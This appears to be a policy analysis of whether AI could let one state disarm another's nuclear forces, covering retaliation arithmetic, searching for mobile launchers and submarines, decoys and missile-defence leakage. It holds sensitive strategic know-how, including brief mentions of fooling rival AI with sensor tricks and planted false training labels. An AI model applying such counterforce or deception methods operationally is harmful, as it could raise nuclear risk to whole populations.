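Production also takes time. Pimpale acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. If flight tests took two years of a ten-year programme, instant design could make the programme at most five times faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions sceptics who expect procurement, production and integration into practice to slow progress further. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) agrees that procurement and caution may cause delays, but predicts that competition will make delay intolerable. Governments can hurry procurement, but they can't test a missile before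 it is built. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would help build missiles faster, so his conclusion depends on a second breakthrough besides superintelligence.

Hitting all forces at once is difficult because the victim needs only one part of its arsenal to survive. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who could reliably destroy every silo but only nine out of ten submarines wouldn't have a disarming strike. Any delay between the attacks on different forces would also warn the remaining ones.

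In Pimpale's most feasible version, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when the victim has fewer weapons dispersed. This timing makes the attack easier to carry out but less plausible politically, because governments usually fear nuclear war during a crisis, when a potential victim would raise its alert level and disperse its forces. A government that feared a surprise attack could also keep more of its forces on patrol all the time.

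The assumption that the victim doesn't adapt is especially weak if the attacker has to build a lot of equipment, because rivals would see large numbers of new satellites and interceptors. An attacker could try to disguise them, but then it couldn't use them to intimidate anyone. Pimpale recognises that displaying the capability might win concessions without a war, but would give the victim time to find countermeasures.

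The size of the AI lead also matters. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and thinks a disarming capability would take two to five years to build. If the lead remained at seven months, China would match the AI that the United States had at the start of the project long before the project was finished. Pimpale thinks a lead could grow, partly because better AI would speed up AI research and partly because governments would stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

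Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a country could keep a large lead in AI. They write that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, so a well-equipped government could steal their models. A government that expected to be disarmed might also sabotage its rival's data centres. They also suggest that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, so a country whose AI, stolen or home-grown, was only slightly behind could still protect itself.

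A more worrying possibility, according to Winter-Levy, is that AI could suddenly help a country make better use of intelligence it already collects. Its rivals might not notice, because nothing new would have been built. One side has sometimes been slow to adapt in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, though Winter-Levy says never good enough for a splendid first strike. A secret improvement in analysis could give a country a similar temporary advantage, but it would still need interceptors for any missiles that escaped the attack.

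AI could also help the victim hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND scholar Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine" that preserves deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon also thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts at disarmament, even attempts designed by superintelligence. Like Pimpale's arguments, these are about likely developments, and the outcome depends partly on how well each side can find or hide particular weapons. A frightened government might also adapt dangerously, by automating its retaliation.

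Pimpale mostly leaves other nuclear states out of his analysis to save space, although he defines a decisive advantage as the ability to disable all other states' arsenals. He notes that NATO's mutual-defence commitment could bring Britain and France into a war if China attacked the United States, but is unsure whether they would honour it. An attacker can't safely assume that they wouldn't. If A had an independent 80 per cent chance of disarming each of three states, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of disarming all three. States that stayed out of the war would keep their weapons, so destroying one rival's arsenal wouldn't make A the only nuclear power.

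No government could test a complete disarming strike. It could test an interceptor against its own decoys, but not against decoys a rival had kept secret. Testing malicious software on a rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack, and a simulated network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. An engineer would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a component failed less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas the complete plan would never have been tested. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even if the answer were correct, it would be hard to distinguish from a confident mistake.

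Pimpale thinks the success of an attack depends partly on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two". Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute about this. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. Others, including the US government for many years, have favoured "damage limitation", arguing that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

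This dispute affects how effective the attack must be. An attacker would have to destroy or intercept 99.7 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads to leave no more than two, or 96.7 per cent if it could tolerate 20. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. A supporter of damage limitation could call that a partial success, but the attack would not be too large to answer. Anyone who claims that a victim couldn't retaliate should therefore say how many surviving warheads they consider negligible.

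### How likely are all six requirements together?

An attacker's chance of meeting all six of Pimpale's requirements depends on how the requirements are linked, as well as on the chance of meeting each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of meeting each is 80 per cent. If meeting one made no difference to the chance of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If a single AI lead secured either all six or none, the chance of meeting them all would be 80 per cent.

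The true probability could lie between these figures. Cheaper hardware might help with most of the military requirements, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a leader's reluctance to start a nuclear war. Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons could reduce that reluctance by killing fewer civilians. Winter-Levy notes that American leaders did not use their early nuclear monopoly for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. If the five military requirements were either all met or all missed, and the political one was independent of them, the chance of meeting all six would be 64 per cent.

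The overall chance could also be lower than 26 per cent, because progress on one requirement might make another harder. A country that visibly built thousands of interceptors might prompt its rival to send more submarines to sea. In principle, the overall chance could even be zero, because six 20 per cent chances of failure add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one requirement could fail every time. But the requirements are also partly interchangeable, since an attacker with better missile defences could miss more launchers and still succeed. Multiplying the six probabilities would then underestimate the attacker's chances.

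*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how the probability of success might affect a decision to attack:

$$V = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{p}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a disarming strike succeeds, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* is a loss it suffers whether the strike succeeds or fails. *V* is how much success must be worth for attacking to be as good as waiting. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, *V* is about 290 when *p* is 26 per cent, about 26 when *p* is 80 per cent, and about 2 when *p* is 99 per cent. This assumes that a leader would accept some chance of national catastrophe for a large enough gain. A leader who refused any substantial risk of losing cities would reject an attack with either a 26 or an 80 per cent chance of success.

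Aschenbrenner and Pimpale's argument therefore works only if the AI lead brings all the requirements within reach together and makes each of them almost certain. If a leader demanded a 99 per cent chance of overall success, each requirement would need at least a 99 per cent chance even if they all succeeded or failed together, and about 99.8 per cent if they were independent. Relying on the same AI for every requirement would also make failure worse. If the AI misjudged the victim's countermeasures, the same mistake might spoil the search for submarines, the attack on mobile launchers and the missile defence, leaving the attacker to face most of the victim's arsenal.

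Winter-Levy and Lalwani can argue that the requirements are largely independent, because submarines, silos and command networks have different weaknesses and their owners can protect them in different ways. Or they can accept that one lead might help meet all of them and argue that it still wouldn't provide enough certainty. Goldstein and Salib need neither argument, since they claim only that the outcome is uncertain and that both possibilities are dangerous. To refute all four, someone would have to show that a particular country could get a large lead, keep it while building the necessary forces, and know before attacking that those forces would work.

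## Estimating how many weapons survive to retaliate

If Country A attacks Country B's nuclear forces, the damage A suffers in return depends on how many warheads B can still deliver. The standard calculation multiplies four terms:

$$R = S \times C \times T \times P$$

*R* is the average number of warheads that reach their targets. *S* is the number that survive A's attack, *C* is the chance that someone orders retaliation and the forces receive the order, *T* is the share of weapons that work, and *P* is the share that gets past A's missile defence. If 100 warheads survive and *C*, *T* and *P* are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, B delivers 36 on average.

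Halving any one term halves the retaliation, so A can look for the term that is easiest to reduce. The three ways of defeating retaliation in the 80,000 Hours interview each reduce a different term: destroying the arsenal reduces *S*, disabling the command network reduces *C*, and missile defence reduces *P*. Anyone who claims that autonomy has weakened deterrence should be able to say which term has changed and by how much.

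### How autonomy affects each term

*S* depends on how well A can find and hit B's weapons, and how well B can hide, move or protect them. Autonomy in detection matters most. Software that recognises launchers in satellite images lowers *S* if A has it, while software that warns a submarine's crew that they are being followed raises *S* if B has it. Autonomous steering and quick damage assessment can also lower *S* by helping A make up for missiles that fail or miss.

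*C* covers two events. Someone with authority must decide to retaliate, and the order must then arrive. Software that finds working communication links raises *C*, AI-assisted cyberattacks could lower it, and some states may adopt automatic retaliation to raise it, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains.

*T* covers everything from ignition to detonation. B can estimate most of *T* by test-firing missiles without live warheads, so *T* is usually easier to estimate than the other terms. Autonomous fault-checking and navigation can raise *T*, but an error in shared guidance software could lower it for every missile at once.

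*P* depends on A's interceptors and on how B's warheads fly. In the examples below A has no missile defence, so *P* is 1.

### An invented force of 300 warheads

Suppose B has 300 warheads: 100 in silos, 100 on mobile launchers and 100 on five submarines, all at sea. Each silo and launcher holds one warhead, and each submarine carries 20. The table compares an attack using ordinary intelligence with one in which AI has improved every part of A's search and targeting.

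| Force | Warheads before | Losses, ordinary attack | Left | Losses, AI-assisted attack | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 100 | 90% | 10 | 98% | 2 |
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 80% | 20 | 95% | 5 |
| Submarines | 100 | 50% | 50 | 90% | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 73% | 80 | 94% | 17 |

In this example, AI lets A destroy another 63 of B's warheads: 40 on submarines, 15 on mobile launchers and 8 in silos. Better attacks on silos make little difference because A could already destroy nearly all the silos without AI. With these figures, the claim that AI has disarmed B depends mostly on whether A can find B's submarines.

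The figures also depend on B's alert level. As Pimpale notes, Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries keep only some of their missile submarines on patrol. If only two of B's five submarines were at sea, A could destroy the other three in port without searching for them. Any estimate of surviving weapons should therefore include the assumed alert level.

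### What an average of 17 leaves out

Each of B's submarines carries 20 warheads, so B could have 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 left at sea, but never exactly ten. An average of ten can come from very different probabilities for these outcomes.

Suppose that A has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine, and that its success against one has no effect on its chances against the others. The chance of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives. Now suppose that A relies on a single detection method that works against all five or none. A still has a 90 per cent chance against each submarine, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all five survive. The table assumes that seven warheads survive on land in every case.

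| Submarines left | Warheads left, including seven on land | Chance if A finds each independently | Chance if A finds all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 59% | 90% |
| 1 | 27 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | 7% | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 67 or 87 | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 107 | 0.001% | 10% |

Both cases average 17 surviving warheads, but A's leader might see them very differently. A leader willing to absorb at most seven warheads would have a 59 per cent chance of an acceptable result if A found each submarine independently, and a 90 per cent chance if a single method found either all of them or none. A leader most concerned about the worst case would focus on the single method's one-in-ten chance of facing 107 warheads, which is almost impossible with independent detection. B also has reason to dislike the single method, because it makes the loss of the whole submarine force much more likely.

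The seven warheads on land are also an average. If each silo, launcher and submarine survived or was lost independently, at the loss rates for the AI-assisted attack, the chance that nothing survived would be about 0.05 per cent. If each of the three forces survived or was lost as a whole, independently of the other two, that chance would be 84 per cent. The average number of surviving warheads would be 17 in both cases.

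### Why shared software makes failures coincide

In a common-cause failure, one fault or mistaken assumption makes many parts of a system fail together. AI makes such failures more likely because separate systems often share training data or an underlying model.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until they capture patterns in the data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that these patterns let it generalise to similar data. Two models trained on the same pictures of launchers may therefore both miss a launcher that looks unlike any in the pictures. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Boulanin for SIPRI, warns that such systems can fail spectacularly when their task or surroundings differ even slightly from those in training, and that an opponent might defeat them by playing a simple trick on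 a sensor. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

Shared errors hurt the attacker when it relies on several searches to check one another. Suppose A has two detection programs, each of which misses a given submarine 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five submarines escapes falls from 41 to 5 per cent. If both programs were trained on the same recordings and miss the same submarines, the second adds almost nothing. Programs from ten different contractors may also share their errors if all ten are adaptations of the same model.

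A common cause can also endanger many of the victim's weapons at once. If one program planned the movements of all B's mobile launchers, a rival who worked out its patterns could predict where every launcher would go. If all five submarines used the same software to listen for pursuers, a sound it failed to recognise could endanger all of them. Using different software and letting different crews make their own choices would make B's forces somewhat less efficient, but harder for A to find all at once. Common causes can also be unrelated to software, such as keeping every mobile launcher in a known garrison.

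Real detection methods probably fall between complete independence and all-or-nothing. Suppose A has a 98 per cent chance of finding each submarine if B has no good countermeasure, but only an 18 per cent chance if B has one, and there is a 10 per cent chance that B has one. A's overall chance of finding any one submarine is still 90 per cent. The chance that at least one survives is now 19 per cent, and if B has the countermeasure, about four survive on average, carrying roughly 80 warheads. A is mostly uncertain about whether B has the countermeasure, and more practice against submarines without it wouldn't help A find out.

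### Finding mobile launchers

The modern case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find owes much to *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017). It argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, because more accurate weapons had made silos less safe and better remote sensing had made concealment less reliable. It recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) likewise described a growing ability to attack nuclear forces, even mobile ones. A 2023 symposium paper published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, said that nobody should be surprised to read that AI was being used to search for mobile nuclear weapons, but using AI for the search doesn't show that it finds most of them.

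Loss and Johnson (2019) argued in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that it would not in the foreseeable future, because the training data were too poor. Pictures of commercial trucks are plentiful, but verified pictures of missile launchers are scarce. A program trained on such a collection can score well by calling almost everything a truck. With 10,000 pictures of trucks and 100 of launchers, it would be right 99 per cent of the time even if it never identified a launcher.

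Engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers to correct the imbalance, but Loss and Johnson expected that the program would then mistake more trucks for launchers. Even a low error rate could ruin an attack plan. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 similar-looking trucks, and a program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks. It would produce 1,095 alerts, only 95 of them for launchers. The attacker would have to check or strike more than 1,000 vehicles and would still miss five launchers.

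Loss and Johnson gave other reasons for doubt. A vehicle's shape doesn't always reveal its function. A program that learns every pattern in its training pictures, including accidental ones, may fail badly on new pictures, while one that learns only the strongest patterns will often be wrong about individual vehicles. The owner can also hide its launchers, change their design or plant misleading data. No one can test the program in a real disarming strike. They pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles despite controlling the air.

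Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, accepted many of these limits but thought Loss and Johnson were wrong to treat image recognition in isolation. Spies, aircraft and satellites supply other evidence, and human analysts can check a program's suggestions. Knowledge of how an army normally operates can narrow the search before the program analyses any images. Kallenborn also thought that an attacker wouldn't need reliable detection every day, because it could wait for a brief period when it happened to know where everything was.

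Some of Loss and Johnson's 2019 argument is now dated. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments parade mobile launchers in public, and that many pictures of them are available, along with details such as weight and speed. He thinks finding them is a fairly natural use of AI, which could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Loss and Johnson also wrote that AI couldn't learn rich concepts from a few examples, which is much less true of current models. Their points about deliberate concealment and the lack of a realistic test still stand, because they don't depend on how good image recognition is.

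In the ordinary attack, A has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of B's five submarines. If these chances were independent of one another and from day to day, A would find all five on about 3 per cent of days, so Kallenborn's window could open on about 11 days a year. But A would also have to know that it had found all five, which means knowing how many were at sea and that none of its contacts was a decoy. If A had an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, it would almost never find them all on the same day. A window might realistically open only if something exposed all the launchers at once, such as their all being in garrison.

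Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) that even an attacker that found every launcher would need time to send the positions to its forces and strike. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce that area to a ninth. For any given delay, doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster driving among the cheap, low-tech countermeasures. Roads, rivers and hills would make the real area smaller.

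Researchers disagree about how well owners use such advantages. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that existing studies greatly underestimated how hard mobile launchers were to track because the studies assumed the owners would operate them badly. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could track China's launchers persistently, but concluded that their survival in a nuclear attack was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for imprecise intelligence by bombarding a larger area, but those warheads are then unavailable for other targets.

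According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), an attacker's main obstacle is having to find and follow every mobile nuclear system a country has. A program that locates most launchers could still be very valuable in a conventional war, where missing some would be tolerable. American forces worry that their own launchers could be found this way. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) says that the survival of new Army and Marine Corps mobile missile units in the region is in question, and that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial to protecting them. This concern is good evidence that mobile launchers are becoming easier to find, but much weaker evidence that a nuclear arsenal could lose all of them at once.

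### Whether AI helps the hider more

Edward Geist argues that AI could thicken the fog of war, which would directly affect *S*. Suppose A sets aside 200 warheads for B's 100 mobile launchers, and that one warhead destroys one vehicle. If A knows where every launcher is, none survives. If B adds 400 decoys that A can't tell from launchers, A can strike only 200 of 500 vehicles, and about 60 launchers survive. If A's software can recognise half the decoys, 300 candidates remain and about 33 launchers survive. A can strike every possible launcher only if its software recognises at least three-quarters of the decoys and rejects no real launchers.

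B can use several forms of deception. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and vehicles built to look and behave like launchers. Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Kallenborn proposes using underwater drones to imitate submarines and planting false labels in a rival's training data. AI could help make decoys that move and sound like real launchers or submarines.

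If A gets hold of a decoy, it can train its software to recognise others like it, and B must keep its own forces from confusing decoys with launchers. Deception still favours B when both sides have equally good AI, because B's decoys have to fool A only on the day of the attack and only about some of the weapons, while A's software has to be right about nearly all of them. If A's AI is far enough ahead, that could outweigh B's advantage.

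### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks almost all radar and other electromagnetic signals, so searchers depend mainly on sound. But oceans are noisy, and nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided under water. Optimists about AI argue that software could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and recognise a submarine that a human listener would miss. Underwater drones might search continuously.

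Lieber and Press based part of their case on the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that this history could show how vulnerable submarines had been and might become, but not how vulnerable they were at the time of writing. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) complained that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for their judgment about American missile submarines.

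Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on who owns them, who is hunting them and where. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so their navies keep them closer to home and protect them with ships, aircraft and other submarines.

Two recent studies give reasons to doubt that AI will change the balance. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that algorithms can extract only limited information from data full of noise, jamming and deception. A more sensitive search detects more submarines but also raises more false alarms, and better processing can't fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea. He finds that the range at which submarines can hear one another appears to be shrinking despite improvements in sonar.

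Stefanick also thinks that new sensors will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. A country can install and maintain sensors and drones in its own waters far more easily than an attacker can thousands of kilometres away. An attacker must also be able to sink the submarines it finds. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in its whole navy in 2022. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

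Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could improve detection, and he calls this improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. A summary of the study applies this conclusion to forces that can currently survive an attack, so it is less reassuring for a country whose submarines are already easy to follow.

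Some analysts are more worried. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, warned that avoiding detection might become impossible. An earlier report in the same series had reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2026, Horowitz told a US congressional commission that uncrewed underwater vehicles could transform the naval balance in the Indo-Pacific. Horowitz (2026) also testified that China could easily end up ahead in fielding new undersea technology over 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity and tolerates more risk.

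This testimony is more consistent with the sceptical studies than it appears. Horowitz expects the greatest difficulty in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait, which American missile submarines can avoid. In his article on strategic stability, he doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent enough to undermine missile submarines. The drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, and their small size limits their power and communications. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

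Pimpale's forecast is harder to compare with these studies because it assumes far cheaper equipment. Stefanick's limits on signal processing would still apply, but the cost of covering an ocean with sensors might no longer be prohibitive. The evidence strongly suggests that submarines will remain hard to find for the next few years. Longer-range forecasts depend more on how fast AI speeds up engineering, and studies of sonar are of little help in predicting that.

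### Reporting the result

An estimate of retaliation should give the chances of different outcomes as well as the average, and should account for possible failure of the command network. In the AI-assisted attack, where A finds all the submarines or none, suppose that B's order has a 90 per cent chance of reaching all its forces and that 90 per cent of its weapons work. The formula gives an average of 14 warheads delivered, but B has an 81 per cent chance of delivering about six, a 9 per cent chance of delivering about 96, and a 10 per cent chance of delivering none.

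Command may also be the term that technology has weakened most. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that more accurate weapons and better sensing have made nuclear forces easier to destroy, "especially" their command systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy is more cautious, noting that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. He considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the most uncertain. Even if a cyberattack only delayed an order, the delay would give A more time to find and strike the remaining forces, so a temporary fall in *C* could also reduce *S*.

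A single value for *C* can mislead, because the weapons that are hardest to find are often the hardest to reach with an order. Suppose the order reaches, on average, 98 per cent of B's land-based warheads but only 74 per cent of those on submarines, which averages 90 per cent over the original 300 warheads. In the ordinary attack, 50 of the 80 surviving warheads are on submarines, so the order reaches an average of about 66, while a single figure of 90 per cent would give 72. Analysts should therefore calculate each force separately and add the results. They should also ask whether the same fault could cut off all the forces. Two routes that each work 90 per cent of the time would both fail only 1 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but a shared fault would make that more likely.

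Every estimate should also have an expiry date, because a software update can improve or ruin a detection system in days. Boulanin's volume warns that military AI is hard to assess from outside because it is software, so a state could easily misjudge what a rival's AI can do. A correct estimate could encourage that mistake if people kept citing it after the software changed.

Long-range forecasts of AI have a poor record. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected that it would be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research by itself. Individual answers ranged from about 15 to almost 85 years. Less than ten years later, Pimpale writes that leading AI systems have begun to make new mathematical discoveries, although they still lack much of the creativity that research requires.

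Physical conditions also change, usually more slowly. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how a warming ocean could affect submarine detection, which depends on how sound travels through water. An analyst might recheck estimates of launcher recognition every year, and immediately after a major new model appears or the owner changes its decoys. Estimates based on submarine noise and sea conditions might last five years, while those based on silo strength might last until the attacker fields a more accurate missile.

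## Comparing the salvo with the missile defence

Country B's surviving missiles still have to get past Country A's missile defence. The share that gets through is the leakage, *P* in the retaliation formula. It depends mainly on how many interceptors A can fire at each warhead and how often an interceptor hits.

### How leakage depends on the number of survivors

Suppose A has 100 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the warhead it is aimed at. Suppose also that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, that A spreads its shots evenly, and that all of B's surviving weapons receive their orders and work. On average, one shot per warhead lets through half the warheads, two shots a quarter and three an eighth. If 80 warheads survive, A can fire two interceptors at each of 20 warheads and one at each of the other 60. On average, 5 of the 20 and 30 of the 60 arrive,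 a total of 35.

The table repeats this calculation for the survivor numbers from the invented attacks on B's 300 warheads.

| Result of A's first strike | Warheads B fires | A's shots | Average arrivals | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike | 300 | One at 100, none at 200 | 250 | 83% |
| AI-assisted, all five submarines escape | 107 | One at 100, none at 7 | 57 | 53% |
| Ordinary attack | 80 | Two at 20, one at 60 | 35 | 44% |
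| AI-assisted, one submarine escapes | 27 | Four at 19, three at 8 | 2 | 8% |
| AI-assisted, no submarine escapes | 7 | 14 or 15 at each | Almost none | Almost 0 |

*P* therefore changes with *S*. When the number of survivors falls to about a third, from 80 to 27, the number of arrivals falls to about a sixteenth, from 35 to 2. A defence that would barely reduce an attack by B's full force can stop most of what remains after a successful first strike, so better searching and better interception reinforce each other.

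This also makes average survivor numbers more misleading. The AI-assisted attack left 17 warheads on average, and 100 interceptors would let through 0.3 of 17. But averaging arrivals over all the possible outcomes gives 1.7 if A finds each submarine independently, and 5.7 if A finds either all the submarines or none. An analyst therefore has to calculate the leakage for each outcome before averaging, because the defence works well against small numbers of warheads but badly against large ones.

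A would not be safe even though, on average, few of the 27 warheads would get through. It fires three or four interceptors at each warhead but has only a 10 per cent chance of stopping all 27. A fault shared by all the interceptors would make the defence less effective, because four shots that all hit or all miss together are no better than one.

### What better coordination can add

A can spread its shots evenly only if every launcher receives the others' target assignments. Suppose that 100 warheads arrive and A has 100 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. If each interceptor is assigned to a warhead at random, about 37 warheads have no interceptor assigned to them while others have two or three, and about 61 get through. If A fires one interceptor at each warhead, about 50 get through.

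Coordination thus stops another 11 warheads without any new hardware. Without coordination, A would need about 38 more interceptors to do as well. If A doubled its interceptors to 200, about 37 warheads would get through with random assignment and 25 with perfect assignment.

With the original 100 interceptors, each of which hits half the time, no assignment software could stop more than 50 warheads on average. Software that made each interceptor more accurate would raise that limit, but only as far as the interceptor's sensors and thrusters allowed.

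A could also fire some interceptors, see which warheads survive, and fire again. Against 27 warheads, it might fire two at each, then use its remaining 46 interceptors on the seven or so that survived. The average number of warheads getting through would fall from 2 to about 0.1. Against 80 warheads, firing in two rounds would reduce the average only from 35 to 30, because A would have 20 interceptors left for the second round.

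The attacker's salvo follows the same pattern. Suppose A fires 120 single-warhead missiles at B's 100 silos. One missile in ten fails at launch, and each warhead that flies has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If A assigns every target in advance, about 16 silos survive. If software detects the failed launches and reassigns their targets to later missiles, about 9 survive. Without the software, A would need about 163 missiles to get the same result. But if A had only 60 missiles, it would destroy about 49 silos with or without the software. Coordination therefore helps most when a side has weapons to spare, and it can't make up for a shortage.

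### What autonomy offers each side

Saturation occurs when more warheads arrive at once than a defence can engage. Suppose A's radars can guide only 25 interceptors a minute. If B's 80 warheads arrive over four minutes, A can use all 100 interceptors, and 35 warheads get through. If all 80 arrive within one minute, A can use only 25 interceptors, and about 68 warheads get through.

Timed arrival doesn't require much autonomy, because planners can calculate a ballistic missile's flight time and stagger the launches. It would be harder for crews that had survived a first strike but lost contact with one another. Software that let them agree on a new schedule, or that followed rules they had agreed on beforehand, could help them more than it would help an undamaged force. Retargeting would let B cover the most important targets with its remaining missiles, although it wouldn't increase the number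 of warheads that arrived.

Decoys make the defender waste shots. If B sends 80 decoys with its 80 warheads and A can't tell them apart, A's 100 interceptors face 160 objects and about 55 warheads get through. If A's software recognises half the decoys, about 47 get through, and if it recognises all of them, the number falls back to 35. Recognising every decoy has the same effect here as doubling the number of interceptors, so it is potentially the most valuable job for AI on the defender's side.

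Sorting is also risky. If the software mistakes 5 per cent of the real warheads for decoys, A will not shoot at them. Against 80 warheads, this adds about one arrival. Against 27, it raises the average number of arrivals from about two to about three. More interceptors won't help with the warheads that A has dismissed.

The defender gains more from fast decisions than the attacker does, because the attacker can choose when to begin. Authorising software to fire an interceptor is also less dangerous than authorising it to fire a nuclear missile. A mistaken interception might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite, which would be serious but would not by itself start a nuclear attack.

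### American homeland interceptors

The 44 American interceptors that Pimpale counts are in Alaska and California. They are meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. His 55 per cent success rate is close to their record in tests, where a little over half of about 20 attempted interceptions have succeeded since 1999. Test crews knew that a target was coming, so the rate might be lower in a surprise attack with unfamiliar decoys. At 55 per cent, 44 interceptors would let through an average of 0.3 warheads in an attack with 10, and about 8 in an attack with 27.

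Adding more interceptors of this kind is expensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimates that another 40 interceptors and silos would cost about $5 billion in 2020 dollars, or $125 million for each interceptor and silo. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports a Pentagon estimate that developing and buying 31 of the planned successor interceptors would cost $498 million each. Most of that is for development, and the 21 operational interceptors account for $2.3 billion, or about $110 million each.

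### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has a much narrower first goal. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage would address a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", according to *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The Pentagon plans to complete that stage by 2028, mainly by connecting systems it already has. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology such as directed-energy weapons.

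Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting the executive order's aims would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures cover different periods and probably different systems, because the Pentagon has not published its full design and refused CBO's requests for briefings. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

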